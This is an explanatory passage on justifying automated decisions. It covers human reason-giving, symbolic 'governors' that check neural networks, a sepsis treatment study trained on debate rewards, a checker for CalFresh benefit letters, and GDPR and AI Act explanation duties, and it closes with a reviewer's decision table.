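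Peters draws on experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures. Most participants didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. When they chose again later, they tended to pick the face they had defended. In a similar study, some participants received false feedback about their political views. Many adopted the views the feedback had attributed to them, and the change could last a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

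An ordinary explanation method has no such effect on the model. Suppose a system predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the explanation cites age because the two are correlated. The explanation will remain wrong until a person notices and corrects it. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent for this reason. Part of the argument is weak. Peters infers from the rarity of complaints about inconsistency that people mostly live up to their stated reasons, but most people cannot compare one official's decisions with each other.

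A governor can provide some of the missing discipline. If it blocks a payment because an out-patient's spouse lives only 40 miles away, it will apply the same condition to the next claimant, whatever the network's output. The network does not change, but the combined system applies its reasons consistently wherever the norms determine the outcome. Benzmüller and Lomfeld also suggest training the black box on the reasons, so that its outputs gradually come to match the reasoning. Peters expects that such feedback would often defeat the purpose of using a black box, because constraining the model would reduce its accuracy.

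### Training on justifications for sepsis treatment

Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, tested a form of this feedback on treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used hospital records of 18,585 patients, each described by 44 features. The system chose among 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure.

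During training, two agents debate the system's proposed treatment and an alternative from a baseline system. They take turns presenting features of the patient until there are six. A judge, which is itself a small neural network, sees only those six and decides which treatment they support better. The system then learns from a combined reward:

reward = (1 − λ) · clinical reward + λ · debate reward

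With λ = 0, the system learns only from clinical results, and with λ = 1, only from the debates. Systems trained partly on debates chose treatments that the judge strongly favoured, with hardly any loss in estimated clinical performance. This is mild evidence against Peters's worry, though performance and justifiability did trade off to some extent. The training affects only which treatments the system chooses, and does not make the system choose them because of the features that the agents cite.

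Sukovic and Radanovic also tested how well different selections of features helped the judge. They paired the treatment a clinician had given with a random alternative and counted the clinician's choice as the justified one, so a judge that guessed would be right half the time.

| How the six features were chosen | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 65% |
| Highest SHAP scores | About 70% |
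| By agents arguing for the clinician's treatment | Nearly 90% |
| Three by an agent trained without an opponent, three by an opponent | 38% |
| Three by an agent trained in debate, three by an opponent | About 85% |

SHAP was only slightly better than a random selection. This fits the distinction between causes and reasons, since the features that most influenced a system's choice need not be the ones that best support it. But the comparison favours the agents, because they had been trained to persuade this particular judge. In the test that produced the figure of nearly 90 per cent, they were also given the treatment to defend.

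The test with an opponent is more informative for a governor. An agent that had never faced an opponent chose evidence that looked convincing at first, but once an opponent added three more facts, the judge usually preferred the wrong treatment. A derivation that omits an exception has the same weakness, because adding the exception can overturn its conclusion.

The experiment does not test the 2020 proposal itself. It has no written norms or prover, and it assumes that whatever the clinician did was justified.

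### Checking the reasons in a welfare letter

A refused claimant usually sees only a letter, not the feature scores or the derivation. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) describe a system they built to check whether the reason in such a letter is compatible with the law. They applied it to CalFresh, California's version of the federal food benefit, where the letter is often the only public account of how the agency applied the rules.

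A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates each regulation into a logical rule and stores it with its citation. It also translates the agency's stated reason. Another part of the program extracts the facts of the case from an appeal hearing record. A solver then checks whether the rules, the facts, the reason and the outcome can all be true at once. If they can't, it returns a small set of conflicting rules with their citations.

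In one case, an agency had ended benefits for a man living alone because his income was too high. The relevant rule is

GrossIncome > Limit(HouseholdSize) → ¬Eligible

His monthly income was $2,678.41 and the limit used in the test was $2,082, so the solver found no conflict. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the stated reason, the solver reported a conflict and identified the income rule.

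Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla evaluated the system on 50 appeal cases, ten for each of five topics, and created a second version of each case by reversing the outcome. The solver judged about 98 per cent of the 100 versions correctly. It did less well at identifying the relevant provision, with F1 scores ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. They report that the expected provision was consistently among those returned. If it always was, a score of 0.51 means that only about a third of the provisions returned for income cases were the expected ones.

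Reversing the outcome creates an obvious contradiction. A real letter is more likely to use an outdated limit or overlook an exception, and the evaluation included no planted errors of that kind. The check is also weaker than the governor's because it tests only whether the letter is consistent with the rules and facts, not whether the decision follows from them. A letter that gives an irrelevant reason might pass because no rule contradicts that reason.

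Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla stress that a failed check does not mean the decision was wrong, since an agency can refuse an ineligible person for a bad reason. Their system doesn't examine how the agency reached its decision, so it works equally well for a neural network, a fixed set of rules or a caseworker. It therefore can't detect a discriminatory cause hidden behind a lawful reason.

### What European law requires

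The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that affect them significantly. Article 22 allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if a contract requires them, the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached.

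*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) concerned a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The company that made the assessment told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and withheld the rest, citing trade secrecy. A court-appointed expert thought she needed the formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value.

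According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling requires the company to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person assessed can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but just giving her an algorithm is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

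The words "actually applied" are hard to reconcile with a purely after-the-fact justification. If a network refuses a loan because of a postcode and a governor then finds an acceptable norm about debt, the norm does not describe how the lender decided. A governor that can block the decision fits the wording better, because its check is part of the procedure, but an honest account would still have to cover the network too. The Court's suggestion about different data fits counterfactuals much better than feature scores.

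Buying the score from another company does not necessarily avoid these duties. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports that, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if another company "draws strongly" on it.

The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for high-risk systems. Article 13 covers a system's ability to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output" (quoted in tianpan.co's *The Explainability Trap*, 2026), which the supplier gives to the organisation using the system. Article 86 gives affected people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Explaining the system's role requires information about causes, while the main elements of a welfare decision would presumably include the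 legal grounds.

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes of giving reasons in law: to encourage better decisions, help people challenge them, respect the people involved as autonomous agents, and strengthen the decision-maker's authority. It argues that automated explanations achieve only the last. For example, having to give reasons makes a human official think more carefully, but it does not have this effect on a model. The paper also warns that strengthening authority in this way is dangerous, because a persuasive explanation can manipulate people into accepting a poor decision.

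A governor would do better on some of these points. If no payment or refusal can go ahead without a derivation, the need for reasons does affect decisions. Unlike a list of scores, a derivation also gives the claimant specific facts and norms to dispute. But it could also strengthen unearned authority, since a formal proof looks impressive even when one of its premises is false.

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that people may hold a system responsible if it seems to give its own reasons, which takes attention away from its developers. Explanations can also make applicants appear to have more control over the outcome than they do. A decision letter should therefore name the office responsible for the network and the encoded norms.

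### Four cases for a reviewer

A reviewer at the benefits office has to determine whether the decision is justified under the norms and the complete facts and, separately, whether the governor's justification uses the features that drove the network's decision. The table shows the possible combinations of answers when the network has approved a claim.

| Decision and justification | Example | What the reviewer should do |
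|---|---|---|
| Justified, using the features that drove it | The network and the derivation both rely on the claimant's ten relevant facts | Pay, and keep testing the network on other cases |
| Justified, using different features | She is entitled, but the network ignored patient type and distance | Pay, repair the network, and recheck earlier decisions that no governor checked |
| Not justified, using the features that drove it | Both rely on the ten facts, but the hospital already pays her fares | Stop the payment, add the missing exception, and look for similar claims |
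| Not justified, using different features | The file wrongly lists her husband as an out-patient, and the network ignores patient type anyway | Stop the payment, correct the file, and repair the network |

The reviewer answers the first question by checking the derivation's premises and looking for exceptions. If the derivation fails, another norm may still support the decision, so the reviewer should search again before reversing it. If the search runs out of time, a person has to decide the claim.

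To answer the second question, the reviewer can change the facts in the derivation one at a time and rerun the network, then change them in combination where one fact could make up for another. Even a full match does not prove that the rationale is sound, because the network may combine the right features in the wrong way.

The reviewer can keep the questions separate here because the six conditions allow no discretion. Decisions about loans and job applications are different because the norms often permit either answer. If an applicant was refused because of their religion, a valid derivation about debt does not make the refusal lawful. The reviewer must establish what caused such a decision before treating it as justified.

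A match is most misleading when the hospital already pays the claimant's fares. The explanation, the derivation and the letter would all cite the same ten true facts, and a reviewer who only compared them would approve the payment.
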